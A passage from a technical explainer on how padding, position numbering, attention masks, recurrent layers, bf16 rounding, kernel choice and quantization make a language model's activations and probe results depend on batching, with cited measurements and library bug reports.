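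|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, from scratch | left | learned | 35,591 of 176,778 (20.1%) |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | left | learned | 11,780 of 29,463 (40.0%) |
| BERT, from scratch | right | learned | 0 of 176,778 |
| Qwen3, fine-tuned | left | rotary | 0 of 29,463 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | right | rotary | 0 of 29,463 |

Left padding alone does not cause the instability, because Qwen3 was stable with it. Qwen3's pretraining, which the 180 main classifiers lacked, can't explain its stability, because the pretrained GPT-2 was even less stable than the one trained from scratch.

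These models also differ in many ways besides their position embeddings, so the best evidence for the cause comes from an experiment that changed only the numbering. Kasa and colleagues trained and ran new GPT-2 classifiers with order positions, and changing the padded width changed 0 of 25,986 labels. When they gave the same classifiers column positions, 5,769 labels (22%) changed, which also shows that the test could detect the effect.

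High confidence made changed decisions rarer but did not eliminate them. Where the top class led the next by at least 4 logits (the raw scores before conversion to probabilities), a different width changed 51 of 46,006 decisions between two classes and 312 of 74,745 decisions among more than two. The score could also change a lot while the label stayed the same, which matters for anyone who uses a probe to rank texts or applies a strict threshold. Across all the classifiers, including the unaffected BERT ones, a different padding policy replaced 32% of the texts ranked in the top 1%.

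In one set of fp32 tests, the share of GPT-2 labels that changed between padding to the batch's width and padding to a fixed length fell from 9.9% with 8 texts per batch to 1.6% with 256. The share fell because a large batch is more likely to contain a very long text, which brings its padded width close to the fixed length. But a large batch usually gives a short prompt more padding, which shifts its positions further from those it would have if run alone.

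These experiments show that the shift is large enough to change what models with learned position embeddings compute. None of the experiments involved training a probe, so they don't measure how much accuracy a probe would lose.

### Which numbering to use

Order positions can lower accuracy when a model was trained with column positions. When Kasa and colleagues switched GPT-2 classifiers trained with column positions to order positions only at inference, accuracy fell by up to 9.88 points. However, the switch made the labels stable. Changing the width had altered 16% of labels in one GPT-2 design and 17% in the other before the switch, and it altered none afterwards.

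The reason is that these classifiers had learned to expect column positions. In a left-padded batch, short texts sit in the high-numbered columns, so the vectors for low positions probably got little training. Order positions then put every text at those low positions. The fine-tuned public GPT-2 models did worse after the same switch. Only one label in 29,463 depended on the width, but 5 of the 15 models gave every text the same label. A fix therefore has to preserve accuracy as well as stop labels from changing with the width.

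Neither rule was consistently more accurate. When training and inference used the same rule, average accuracy differed by 0.15 points in one GPT-2 design and 0.32 points in the other, with a different rule scoring higher in each. Order positions made it possible to pad each batch only to its longest text, which roughly doubled processing speed.

Probes on a pretrained model should use the same position numbering as pretraining. The public GPT-2 was trained on unpadded text with positions numbered from zero, so it should get order positions. The accuracy losses above don't contradict this, because they occurred in models trained further with left padding and column positions. Probes on those fine-tuned models should keep column positions and the padded width used in fine-tuning.

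A probe has to be used with the same position numbering it was trained with. If a team trained a GPT-2 probe on activations extracted with column positions and later corrects the numbering, the team should extract the activations again and retrain the probe, because the old probe was not fitted to the new activations.

### Where rotary embeddings fall short

The position shift cancels in rotary models only if the arithmetic is exact, and many researchers run models in bf16, which keeps only about two to three significant decimal digits. In an early GitHub issue about Transformers 4.26.1, *GPT Neox rotary embedding does not work with padding left*, a user found that left padding changed the output scores of GPT-NeoX, a rotary model, and that the problem was worse in bf16. The score differences looked small, but the user reported a huge effect on generated text. According to another comment,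 256 pad tokens were normal in a chat service, where one conversation may have over 1,000 tokens and another about 40.

Participants traced the problem to code that ignored the position ids when rotating the queries and keys, a fault the developers were already fixing in a related model, GPT-J. This does not fully explain the problem, because ignoring the position ids amounts to using column positions, which should be harmless in a rotary model. The larger differences in bf16 suggest that rounding made this harmless shift visible. The participant who pointed to the code acknowledged that it might not be the root cause.

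Rounding can occur in two places, and it is more serious in the position number itself. The bf16 format can represent every whole number up to 256, but only even numbers from there to 512. If the code stores positions in bf16, tokens at 256, 257 and 258 get the numbers 256, 256 and 258, so the first two share a position. A sample implementation posted in the GPT-NeoX discussion creates the positions in the same number format as the rotation speeds, so converting the whole model to bf16 could cause this error.

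Rounding can also affect the rotated vectors, even if the code computes the angles precisely. In the example with 10 degrees per position, the exact product was 0.9848 for both pairs of positions. If the rotated coordinates are rounded to bf16 first, the product is 0.9844 at positions 0 and 1 but 0.9862 at positions 5 and 6. Both pairs are one position apart, but their coordinates differ and so round differently.

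In *When Precision Meets Position*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how shifting position ids changes attention weights in Llama 2 7B. They used 50 texts of 4,096 tokens and shifts of up to 2,000 positions. Their code rotated the query and key vectors in fp32, then converted them to bf16 because the fast attention software required it. The shift changed the attention weights in bf16 but not in fp32. Most of the difference came from attention to the first token, where the error in the scores grew with the length of the text. A randomly initialized model showed a much smaller effect, so pretraining seems to amplify it.

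Their measure sums differences over all layers and attention heads, so it is hard to translate into an error for a probe. The bf16 tests by Zhang and colleagues give a better sense of scale. The accuracy of the rotary models changed by at most 2.2 points, excluding one small model that could hardly do the tasks in bf16 even without a shift. The change was statistically significant only for two Qwen2.5 models, with shifts of 64 or more. These changes are far smaller than the losses in GPT-2. *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (2026) calls the effect of number formats on position encoding underexplored.

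Order positions also remove this source of error, because each token gets the same rotation with or without padding. So they are worth using even for rotary models, although the shape of the batch still causes small rounding differences.

The need is greater for ALiBi models in bf16. With a shift of 256, the BLOOM models lost 0.7 to 3.3 points of accuracy, and with a shift of 1,024 they lost 28 to 36. BLOOM's code adds a number proportional to the earlier token's position to each attention score, instead of computing the distance between the two tokens. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic because the attention weights depend only on differences between scores. But bf16 rounds the added number more coarsely as it grows.

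## What happens when pad tokens are not fully ignored?

If the model treats pad tokens as text, the extracted activation can be wrong even when the code reads the correct column and the position ids are correct. Attention layers then include the padding in their weighted averages. Many newer models also have recurrent layers, which carry information from one token to the next, and an attention mask alone doesn't keep padding out of these layers.

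### How visible padding changes attention

The attention output for a token is a weighted average of value vectors. Let x be the score of a token that it attends to (the scaled product of query and key) and v that token's value. With the padding hidden or visible, the output is

```
hidden:    y  = Σ_real exp(x_i) v_i / Z_real
visible:   y′ = (Σ_real exp(x_i) v_i + Σ_pad exp(x_p) v_p) / (Z_real + Z_pad)
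```

where Z_real is the sum of exp(x) over the real tokens and Z_pad is the same sum over the pad tokens. The first sum in the second line equals Z_real · y. If v̄ is the weighted average of the pad tokens' values, the second sum equals Z_pad · v̄. This gives

```
y′ = (Z_real · y + Z_pad · v̄) / (Z_real + Z_pad)
   = y + f · (v̄ − y),   with f = Z_pad / (Z_real + Z_pad)
```

Visible padding therefore moves the output from y toward the pad tokens' average value by the fraction f.

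For example, if the full stop of "Ice floats." in the left-padded batch gives "Ice" a score of 2 and "floats" and itself a score of 1 each, Z_real is about 12.8. If each of the five pad tokens has a score of 0, each adds exp(0) = 1, so Z_pad is 5 and f is 0.28. A coordinate that should be 1.0 would then become 0.44 if the pad tokens' average for that coordinate were −1.0. The table shows f for other cases. With 125 pad tokens, the prompt would have a padded width of 128.

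| Score of each pad token | 1 pad token | 5 pad tokens | 125 pad tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2% | 28% | 91% |
| −5 | 0.05% | 0.26% | 6.2% |

A pad token with a low score has little effect on its own, but many of them together can still have a noticeable effect. Setting the pad token's vector to zero wouldn't solve this, because a zero key gives a score of 0, as in the first row, and the padding would still receive attention. The mask sets the score to minus infinity (in practice a very large negative number), which makes exp(x) zero.

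Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, prove a general limit on the change, which they needed for a theory of how models learn from examples in a prompt:

```
‖y′ − y‖ ≤ 2C · f ≤ 2C · m · exp(−Δ)
```

Here C is the greatest length of any value vector, m is the number of pad tokens, and Δ is the highest score of any real token minus the highest score of any pad token. With 128 pad tokens, m · exp(−Δ) is 0.86 when Δ is 5, which is too large for the bound to be useful, but only 0.006 when Δ is 10.

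This is the change in one attention step. The next layer starts from slightly wrong activations and adds its own error, so the upper bound that Tong and colleagues derive for a whole model grows with each layer. If each of 32 layers adds an error of 0.01 and passes earlier errors on unchanged, the total is 0.32. If each layer instead enlarges earlier errors by 10%, the total is about 2. These are worst cases, and a real model may dampen errors.

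### Why right padding is safer

With right padding, causal attention keeps the real tokens from attending to pad tokens. Z_pad is therefore zero and y′ equals y exactly in every attention layer, even if the researcher forgets the padding mask.

With left padding, only the mask keeps Z_pad at zero. Without the mask, padding affects the earliest real tokens most because they have the fewest other real tokens to attend to. If all attention scores were equal, padding would make up five sixths of the output for "Ice" and five eighths for the full stop.

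In a rotary model, the visible pad tokens at the start of a row all have the same activation, apart from rounding. They start with the same embedding and can attend only to one another, and any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector. More padding therefore pulls the real tokens' activations more strongly toward the same point. The contamination in a probe's inputs thus depends on how much padding each prompt gets, which depends on the other prompts in its batch.

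BERT and similar models don't use causal attention, so they need a correct mask whichever side the padding is on.

### How a mask goes missing

The tokenizer returns the mask together with the token numbers, and the researcher has to pass both to the model. In the Transformers library the difference is easy to overlook:

```
batch = tokenizer(prompts, padding=True, return_tensors="pt")

model(batch["input_ids"])   # omits the mask
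model(**batch)              # passes the mask
```

Omitting the attention mask doesn't change the shape of the returned arrays. With right padding, a causal model can even give correct activations for the real tokens without a mask, so a script may work for months until someone switches it to left padding. A mask can also be present but wrong, for instance when code rebuilds it from token IDs and the pad token is also the end token.

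Researchers can also lose the mask by registering their own attention function in Transformers, which is useful for recording or editing attention weights. According to Hugging Face's *Warn about forgetting attention mask functions*, a code change from May 2026, the library sets the mask to `None` if the user doesn't also register a mask function. This can silently remove the causal restriction as well as the padding mask. The developer who added the warning ran into this problem in a recent project, where the model started using later tokens.

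Right padding doesn't help in that case. The full stop of prompt A could attend to the five pad tokens after it, and "Ice" could attend to "floats". A probe on a word in the middle of a prompt might then succeed because the activation contains information from later words that should have been masked.

### Measurements with unmasked padding

Himelstein and colleagues deliberately created the missing-mask error by putting between 0 and 128 pad tokens in front of each prompt and marking them all as real in the mask. They tested ten chat models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Gemma, Qwen and Qwen2.5 families.

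To measure the effect on activations, they ran 128 ordinary instructions through each model with and without padding and computed the cosine similarity between the two activations at each layer. They then averaged over layers and prompts:

```
similarity(k) = average of cos(h, h_k)
```

Here h is the activation without padding, and h_k is the activation with k pad tokens. A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

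Similarity fell most in the two Llama 2 models and in the smallest Qwen and Qwen2.5 models. The Gemma models were the most resilient. Himelstein and colleagues suggest that newer Llama versions handle padding better and smaller Qwen models handle it worse. But they compared finished models that differ in many ways, so the cause of the ranking is unclear. The all-ones mask also moved the text to later positions, but all ten models use rotary embeddings, which should cancel that shift, so the drift most likely comes from attention to the padding.

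They also measured the refusal direction, a vector associated with a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Researchers commonly compute it as the average activation for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. It drifted much as the activations did. This is more worrying for probes than the drift of single activations, because a linear probe for harmfulness relies on the difference between activations for harmful and harmless prompts. If padding had moved every activation by the same vector, the subtraction would have removed the change, so padding must have affected the two kinds of prompts differently.

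The two groups of prompts nevertheless stayed about as distinct as before. Himelstein and colleagues compared 128 harmful with 128 harmless prompts using the silhouette score, which is higher when points lie close to their own group and far from the other. The score fell slightly in most models but had no clear relationship with the amount of padding. So a probe trained and tested on contaminated activations might still do well, while one trained on clean activations would use a direction that no longer fits contaminated activations.

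The unmasked padding also changed the text the models generated, including on tests of bias and safety. These results are not evidence against correct padding, because a correct mask makes f zero. The experiment gave every prompt in a comparison the same number of pad tokens, whereas accidentally unmasked padding in a real batch gives short prompts more pad tokens than long ones.

### Recurrent layers need their own protection

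Attention lets a model exclude a column because each token looks back at the earlier tokens individually. A recurrent layer doesn't keep the earlier tokens apart. It summarises them in a state of fixed size and updates the state at each token. In simplified form:

```
s_t = a_t · s_(t−1) + b_t · u_t
```

Here u_t is the input from the current token, b_t controls how much of it enters the state, and a_t controls how much of the old state remains. The layer computes a token's output from the state at that point. An attention mask has no effect on this formula because there are no attention scores to change.

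If a is 0.9, b is 1 and each pad token contributes an input of 1, the state after the five pad tokens in front of "Ice floats." is 4.10 instead of 0. Three tokens later, at the full stop, 2.99 of that remains. With right padding, the pad tokens are processed after the full stop, so they can't affect its activation.

Setting the padding's input to zero works here, unlike in attention, because the state starts at zero and stays there until the first real token. Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues (2024), in *Falcon Mamba*, used this method for a 7-billion-parameter model without attention. Each of its layers also contains a causal convolution, which mixes a token with the few tokens before it. For left-padded batches, they set the pad tokens' hidden states to zero both before and after the convolution. The second step is necessary if the convolution adds a constant, since its output would then be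 nonzero even when its input is zero.

Many recent models are hybrids that combine recurrent and attention layers. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, explains that recurrent layers reduce the computing resources needed to process long texts, while the remaining attention layers let the model look up individual tokens. Qwen's hybrids use three recurrent layers for each attention layer, so a Qwen3.5 model with the default 32 layers has 24 recurrent layers, where an ordinary attention mask would have no effect.

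To handle padding, the Transformers code for Qwen3.5 (Hugging Face, 2025) creates two masks from the one the user supplies. The attention layers get a causal mask that excludes padding. The recurrent layers get a separate mask, which each layer first uses to set the pad tokens' inputs to zero. The projections that follow have no constant term, so their outputs for pad tokens are also zero.

Every recurrent layer has to repeat this step because it zeroes only the layer's input, while the residual stream carries the pad token's own vector to the next layer. The pad columns in the output array are therefore not zero, and an average over all columns would include them. If the researcher passes no mask, the code skips the zeroing. The padding then reaches the first three real tokens directly through the convolution, which spans four tokens by default, and can reach every real token through the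 state.

Other software takes similar precautions. MindStudio's *Qwen3.5 Simulation Support Design Document* lists applying the padding mask as the first of seven operations in the recurrent layer. vLLM, a program for serving models, also prepares a padding mask for these layers in its version for Intel's Gaudi chips.

### An exception for single prompts

One common version of the zeroing function has an exception that matters for extraction. In *modeling_mamba2.py*, the code file of a 7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model on Hugging Face, the function works like this:

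```
if the mask has more than one row and more than one column:
    hidden_states = hidden_states × mask
```

The exception for a single column makes sense because during generation the model processes one new token at a time, and that token isn't padding. The exception for a single row is reasonable only if a prompt that runs alone has no padding. Scripts that pad every prompt to a fixed length break this assumption. If "Ice floats." runs alone with left padding to 128 tokens, the function leaves 125 pad tokens in place, and they enter the state. In a batch with other prompts, the function would handle the same row correctly.

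Researchers usually check a batch against a single run. In this case the error would be in the single run, not the batch, so the reference run should have no padding. Model files often contain their own copy of this function, so the condition is worth checking for the model and library version in use.

Right padding avoids the problem for activations, but not for the stored state of a shared instruction that a researcher reuses for many questions. That state is saved at the end of the row, after the pad tokens. Even with zeroed inputs, the Qwen3.5 code applies the decay factor at each pad token, so the stored state fades as the padding gets longer. Running the shared instruction without padding avoids this.

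### When later tokens change earlier ones

Right padding keeps pad tokens from affecting the text's activations only if later tokens can't influence earlier ones. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Mask Is Not the Model* by running two sequences that differed only in the last token and comparing the activations at all earlier positions in every layer. In a correct causal model, the two runs do the same arithmetic at those positions, so the difference should be exactly zero.

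Two hybrid models, Zamba2-1.2B and Nemotron-H-8B, failed the test. In Zamba2, changing the token at position 400 of a 512-token sequence changed the model's output scores at earlier positions, starting at position 256, by up to 0.0112. In Nemotron-H, the changes started at position 128.

| Model | Chunk size | First affected position | Largest change | After the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zamba2-1.2B | 256 | 256 | 0.0112 | 0 |
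| Nemotron-H-8B | 128 | 128 | 0.74 | 0 |

The two sizes aren't directly comparable because the tests used different sequence lengths and changed tokens in different places. The starting positions are more informative. To process a long sequence quickly, the software cuts it into chunks and passes a state from each chunk to the next. The state entering a chunk should contain information only from earlier chunks. In these two models, the code summed the contributions along the wrong axis of an array, so the incoming state could also include information from the same chunk and later ones. The first chunk was unaffected because it starts from a state of zero.

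Replacing a few lines with the version from the standard Mamba-2 code reduced the difference to exactly zero in both models, which is strong evidence that Kim and colleagues found the cause. The faulty lines were identical in the two model files, so this is one copied mistake, and it doesn't show how common such faults are. Four other implementations of the same calculation in the library used the correct axis.

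Right padding normally guarantees that pad tokens don't affect the activations a probe reads, but this fault removes that guarantee. If a 300-token prompt is right-padded to 512 tokens, its last real token is in Zamba2's second chunk, where the pad tokens after it can affect it. A prompt of up to 256 tokens would be safe regardless of how much padding followed. The size of the effect in a padded batch is unknown, because Kim and colleagues changed ordinary tokens rather than padding, and the zeroing step may reduce the effect of pad tokens.

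The fault is in the library's plain PyTorch code, which runs when optional fast routines are missing. They are always missing on a CPU and often on a research machine with a GPU. Kim and colleagues couldn't test the fast routines, so a production system may or may not have the same problem. They reported the Zamba2 fault to the Transformers developers and proposed a fix. Anyone using either model should check whether the installed version includes the fix.

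Checking the attention mask wouldn't have revealed the fault. Kim and colleagues also inserted 192 artificial leaks into eight models. Comparing activations identified the right layer every time, while checking the mask settings found none of the leaks. The mask check's failure is unsurprising, since they put the leaks into the layers' outputs and left the masks correct, but the real fault was of the same kind.

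Kim and colleagues' own test nearly missed the bug as well, because they first used sequences of 48 tokens, which fit into a single chunk, and the faulty code works correctly on those. They also nearly missed a problem with three Falcon-H1 models, which showed no difference because they had loaded incorrectly and gave the same output for every input. They noticed only because the test also failed to find leaks that they had inserted on purpose.

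Two other hybrids, Jamba and Granite, showed differences of around 0.00001. To test whether these were leaks, Kim and colleagues added progressively stronger noise to a later token's embedding. Making the noise 10,000 times stronger raised the response in Zamba2 about 300-fold, from 0.000025 to 0.0075, while the response in Granite stayed at about 0.000013. A real leak should grow with the change to the later token, so they attributed the Jamba and Granite differences to rounding.

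### A padded width that corrupts image prompts

Padding can also cause problems even when the mask and position ids are both correct. A 2026 case involves Gemma 4 12B Unified, a Google model that accepts images as well as text. According to Hugging Face's *Gemma4 Unified* (2026), the model places small image patches directly among the language model's inputs, without a separate image-processing network.

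In *Bug Report*, the Hugging Face user atbolsh added different amounts of left padding to a 282-token prompt with one image. The script extended the mask correctly and numbered only the real tokens. For 12 of the 13 amounts tested, the model's next-token scores changed by at most about 0.7, which is normal rounding in bf16. With seven pad tokens, the largest change was 40, and the most likely next token became a special marker for audio, although the prompt contained no sound.

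The number seven was a coincidence. After further tests, atbolsh reported that the fault occurs only when the total padded width is one more than a multiple of 32. Here the width was 289, which is nine times 32 plus one. Text-only prompts were unaffected at every padding length tested. Batch size made no difference, since the padded prompt failed in the same way alone and alongside a longer one.

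The longer prompt had 289 tokens and no padding, and its scores in the batch matched those from when it was run alone. This is only weak evidence that unpadded prompts are safe, because both runs had the same critical width, and a fault that affected both equally wouldn't have shown up in the comparison.

The error would be easy to miss in normal use. The software removes the audio marker from the visible text, so the user sees only a slightly worse answer. When asked for a short sentence about the colours in the image, the model wrote a full sentence without padding but only listed coloured rectangles with padding. A user could attribute the difference to chance.

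The report gives only output scores, but the model computes those from the final-layer activation at the last token, so that activation must have changed too. Earlier layers may also be affected, depending on where the fault arises. If padded widths were spread evenly, about one batch in 32 would have the critical width, so a few percent of a dataset's activations could be badly corrupted while the rest were normal. Padding to a multiple of 8 would avoid the problem, because such a width never leaves a remainder of 1.

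The cause is still unclear. The pattern points to an assumption about array sizes somewhere in the code that handles padded image prompts, and atbolsh suspected either the attention mask for image tokens or the step that inserts the image data. Google staff reproduced the problem and passed it to an internal team, but the discussion doesn't record a fix.

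## Why do padded and unpadded runs differ slightly even when everything is set correctly?

A padded and an unpadded run of the same prompt rarely give identical activations, even with the right column, mask and position ids. Computers round the result of each addition, so the total depends on the order in which they add the numbers, and padding changes that order.

### Why the order of addition matters

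Since bf16 has no odd numbers between 256 and 512, a sum of 257 falls halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 256. Adding 256, 1 and 1 therefore has two possible results:

```
(256 + 1) + 1  →  256 + 1  →  256
256 + (1 + 1)  →  256 + 2  →  258
```

The same thing happens with smaller numbers. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bf16. The total is about 1.008 if the two small numbers are added first, but exactly 1 if the 1 comes second. In fp32 both orders give the same result for these numbers, but the order changes the last digits for others, such as 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2.

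Real GPU code is usually more careful than these examples. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021), a documentation page for the library that Transformers runs on, explains that matrix multiplications in 16-bit formats typically keep the running total in fp32. That would give 258 in either order. The trouble comes afterwards, when the software rounds the total to bf16 to store it. Suppose two orders of addition give fp32 totals that differ only slightly:

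```
one order:      256.99997  →  256
another order:  257.00003  →  258
```

The totals differ by 0.00006, but the stored numbers differ by 2. Rounding points here are 2 apart, so two totals this close fall on opposite sides of one only about 3 times in 100,000. But an activation vector may have 4,096 numbers, and if each had that chance, about one vector in eight would contain a changed number. Every later sum that uses the changed number differs by more than before, which makes further changes more likely. So the differences between bf16 activations can grow even though the additions run in fp32.

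By default, PyTorch also lets some GPUs round a few intermediate totals to bf16 during a matrix multiplication, so an error like the one in the 256 example can occur inside the sum too.

### How padding changes the order

A kernel is a small program that runs on the GPU. Libraries have several kernels for the same operation because different ones are fastest for different array sizes, and padding changes the array size. For example, a layer that multiplies activations by a weight matrix stacks the whole batch into one matrix with a row for each token, including padding tokens. Prompt A alone has 3 rows, while the padded batch of three statements has 24.

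*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, explains how the number of rows can affect the sums. The usual kernel divides the output into tiles and assigns each tile to one GPU core, which computes the whole sum for every number in it. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers makes only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, so an Nvidia H100 with 114 cores would have 50 idle. To use the idle cores, the library can split each sum into parts, add the parts on different cores, and combine the results. When there are very few rows, it may also switch to a different hardware instruction, which can add the numbers in another order.

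A short script in the article multiplies the first row of a matrix by a second matrix, once alone and once together with the other 2,047 rows. The largest difference between the two results is 1,669. This case is extreme because the matrix entries range from −1,000 to 1,000. Positive and negative products of up to a million mostly cancel, so the rounding errors are large compared with the remaining sum.

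Attention also adds up values across tokens. Masked pad tokens add exactly zero to this sum, but kernels add tokens in blocks, and left padding moves the real tokens to different places in the blocks. If a block held four tokens, the sum for the full stop of prompt B would be:

```
no padding or right padding:  (Paris + is + in + France) + (.)
left padding to 8 columns:    (Paris) + (is + in + France + .)
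```

Here each word stands for its weighted value vector. Real blocks are larger, so a short prompt may fit into one block with or without padding. Right padding doesn't change the grouping if the library uses the same kernel and block size for both runs, but it may not.

Reusing a stored instruction can also change the grouping. In an example from Thinking Machines, a program has stored 80 tokens and processes 48 new ones, in blocks of 32. If the kernel handles the stored and new tokens separately, it needs five blocks (three for the stored tokens and two for the new ones) instead of the four it would need to process all 128 together.

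The number of prompts can matter even if their length stays the same. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, show this in the code of an attention kernel, which stores earlier tokens in groups called pages. For texts of moderate length, it divides the sum into this many parts:

```
parts = 264 / (8 × batch size), rounded up
```

When a 24-page text is run alone, the formula gives 33 parts, so no part has more than one page. In a batch of 16 such texts, it gives three parts of eight pages for each text. Bao and colleagues examined released kernels that AI agents had written and found that 19 of the 83 with a meaningful batch dimension gave batch-dependent results.

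### A mask can select a different attention kernel

Padding can also change which attention kernel the library uses. The masking code in Transformers (Hugging Face, 2025) checks whether the batch contains any padding. If it doesn't, the code usually creates no mask and marks attention as causal instead. PyTorch can then use flash attention, a fast kernel that processes the tokens block by block. If there is padding, the code builds an explicit mask, which the flash kernel can't use, according to a comment in the file. Explicit masks on Nvidia GPUs work with two other kernels, efficient attention and cuDNN, according to a reply in the PyTorch forum thread *I wonder, what is SDPA backend support matrix for custom attn_mask?*

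These kernels can differ in when they round as well as in the order of addition. By default, PyTorch's plain fallback version of attention converts 16-bit inputs to fp32, does the computation, and converts the result back. Another kernel may round to 16 bits at other points.

The check covers the whole batch, so one pad token anywhere gives every prompt an explicit mask. Prompt C has no padding, but it gets a mask when batched with A and B and none when run alone. Its activations can therefore differ between the two runs even though its own row is the same. Batching prompts of equal length would avoid the explicit mask.

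Models that limit attention to a window of recent tokens are an exception, because the code builds an explicit mask for them whenever the text is at least as long as the window. The library's slower "eager" attention is another exception. It builds a causal mask with or without padding, so the mask doesn't cause a switch there.

Kasa and colleagues measured how padded width affects rounding when positions don't shift. They trained a classifier that has no position encoding, so padding could not change what the model received, and ran it in fp32 at two padded widths. The logits for the 256 texts changed by at most 0.0000076, and no label changed. In a bf16 test that changed only the padded width and not the positions, a GPT-2 classifier's probabilities changed by up to 4.4 percentage points, but none of its 64 labels changed.

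### Repeatable is not the same as batch-invariant

According to Thinking Machines, a language model's forward pass normally uses no kernels whose results depend on the order in which GPU threads finish. Some kernels do have this problem, because their cores add to a shared total as they finish, and people often blame it for the differences between padded and unpadded runs. A test in the Thinking Machines article multiplies the same two bf16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and gets the same bits every time.

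Kasa and colleagues found the same with whole classifiers. Repeating a run with an identical batch gave bit-identical logits in every configuration they tested, on CPU and GPU and in fp32, fp16 and bf16. One of these checks covered 2,304 comparisons, with no differences.

A system can thus be repeatable without being batch-invariant. It gives the same numbers each time it runs the same batch, but may give different numbers for the same prompt in another batch. PyTorch does not guarantee batch invariance. Its documentation warns that the first result of a batched multiplication may differ from the result of doing that multiplication alone.

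Researchers often check an extraction script by running it twice and comparing the files. Identical files show that the script is repeatable, but not that a prompt's activations are independent of its batch, because both runs grouped the prompts in the same way. Fixing the random seed doesn't remove the batch effect either, because it comes from rounding, which involves no random numbers.

On a public server, the batch size changes with the number of other users, so differences between outputs can look random to a user. Thinking Machines generated 1,000 answers to the same prompt with Qwen3-235B, always choosing the most likely next token. There were 80 distinct answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. This is good evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic caused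 the variation.

The same PyTorch code may not give bit-identical results across PyTorch versions or between CPU and GPU. When Kasa and colleagues moved classifiers from a GPU to a CPU without changing the number format, the logits shifted by up to 0.0018 for GPT-2 and 0.000003 for BERT.

### Do the other prompts matter if the shape stays the same?

The differences described so far arise because the other prompts in a batch change its size. Kasa and colleagues tested whether the content of those prompts also matters by replacing them while keeping the number of rows and the padded width fixed. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the logits of the text they tracked stayed bit-identical in all 1,080 GPU comparisons and in every CPU test. This is expected, because no operation in these models mixes one row of the batch into another.

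They also report that reordering the other texts made no difference. This result is harder to interpret than the replacement test, because they shuffled the whole test list before forming batches, which could also change a text's neighbours and its own row.

On the GPU, moving the tracked text to another row shifted the logits by about 0.00001 for GPT-2 and 0.000001 for BERT, without changing any labels. Kasa and colleagues traced this to the matrix multiplications, where the order of addition depended on the row. On the CPU, the results were bit-identical in every row.

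According to Thinking Machines, however, a row's position in the batch makes no difference in most matrix-multiplication libraries. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a study of repeatable text generation, also lists Nvidia's standard library, cuBLAS, as unaffected by it. The disagreement may be due to which kernel was running. Thinking Machines describes one method, stream-K, that splits the sums differently for different tiles, so that a row's position does matter. Kasa and colleagues used an L40S GPU and Gond and colleagues an H100, and the same library can use different kernels on different hardware. It is safer to assume that a row's position can matter.

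Models that run across several GPUs have another source of row effects. The GPUs must add up their partial results. Gond and colleagues point out that ring-based AllReduce, a classical method for doing this, adds them in an order that depends on a token's position in the batch.

Fixing the padded width and batch size removes most of these differences, but the last batch is easy to overlook. With 1,000 prompts in batches of 32, the last batch has only 8 prompts, so its arrays have a different shape from the others.

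### When 8-bit numbers let neighbours in

To save memory and time, some systems store activations as 8-bit whole numbers. The software divides each activation a by a scale s, rounds the result to a whole number between −127 and 127, and multiplies by s again when it needs the value:

```
s = (largest absolute activation) / 127
stored value = s × round(a / s)
```

In static quantization, somebody fixes s in advance. In dynamic quantization, the software computes s while the model is running, and some versions use the largest activation in the whole batch. A neighbour with one large activation then makes the rounding coarser for everyone:

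| Largest activation in the batch | Scale s | 1.00 becomes | 0.10 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.35 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 38.1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0 |

Unlike the rounding effects above, this effect depends on the content of another prompt, even if the shape is fixed. Pad tokens could also change the result if the software includes their activations when it finds the largest one, because the attention mask does not affect this step.

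Kasa and colleagues repeated the replacement test with dynamic 8-bit quantization on a CPU. For GPT-2 classifiers, changing only the other texts changed these shares of predicted labels:

| Batch size | Labels changed |
|---|---|
| 8 | 8 of 384 (2.08%) |
| 64 | 10 of 384 (2.60%) |
| 256 | 14 of 384 (3.65%) |

A larger batch has more texts that could contain an extreme activation, so it makes sense that more labels changed, although the rise was only six labels. The largest change in a logit was 1.32, about 100,000 times the shift from moving a text to another row in floating point. With BERT, at most one label in 192 changed.

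The evidence that the shared scale causes this is strong. With a fixed scale, replacing the neighbours left the logits bit-identical. The effect reappeared when Kasa and colleagues simulated 8-bit rounding in a control that varied only where the scale came from. They also ran a BERT classifier on two Android phones. Changing the other seven texts in a batch moved the probabilities of all 64 test texts under dynamic quantization and of none under static quantization. Dynamic methods that compute a separate scale for each prompt don't have this problem, so it's worth checking which kind a quantized model uses.

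### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models replace the feedforward step with a set of alternative networks called experts. In each such layer, a small router scores the experts for every token and sends the token to the few that score highest. With this routing, the batch can affect an activation in two more ways.

Some implementations limit how many tokens an expert may take from a batch. Suppose four experts share the 24 columns of the three statements, each token goes to one expert, and each expert takes at most six tokens. If the software doesn't exclude padding from routing, the five pad tokens in front of "Ice floats." will probably all go to the same expert, because they start with the same embedding. If "Ice" and "floats" are also routed there, "Ice" gets the last place, and "floats" has to skip the expert or go to another one. With right padding, the real tokens of prompt A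 would come first. Software for running finished models often sets no such limit, which removes this problem.

When two experts have nearly equal scores for a token, a tiny rounding error can cause a large change in the token's activation. Between 2 and 4, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.016 apart. If the experts score 2.000 and 2.016, a single rounding step can make them tie, and a slightly larger change can reverse their order. The token may then go to a different expert, and the size of the change in its activation depends on how much the two experts' outputs differ rather than on the size of the rounding error.

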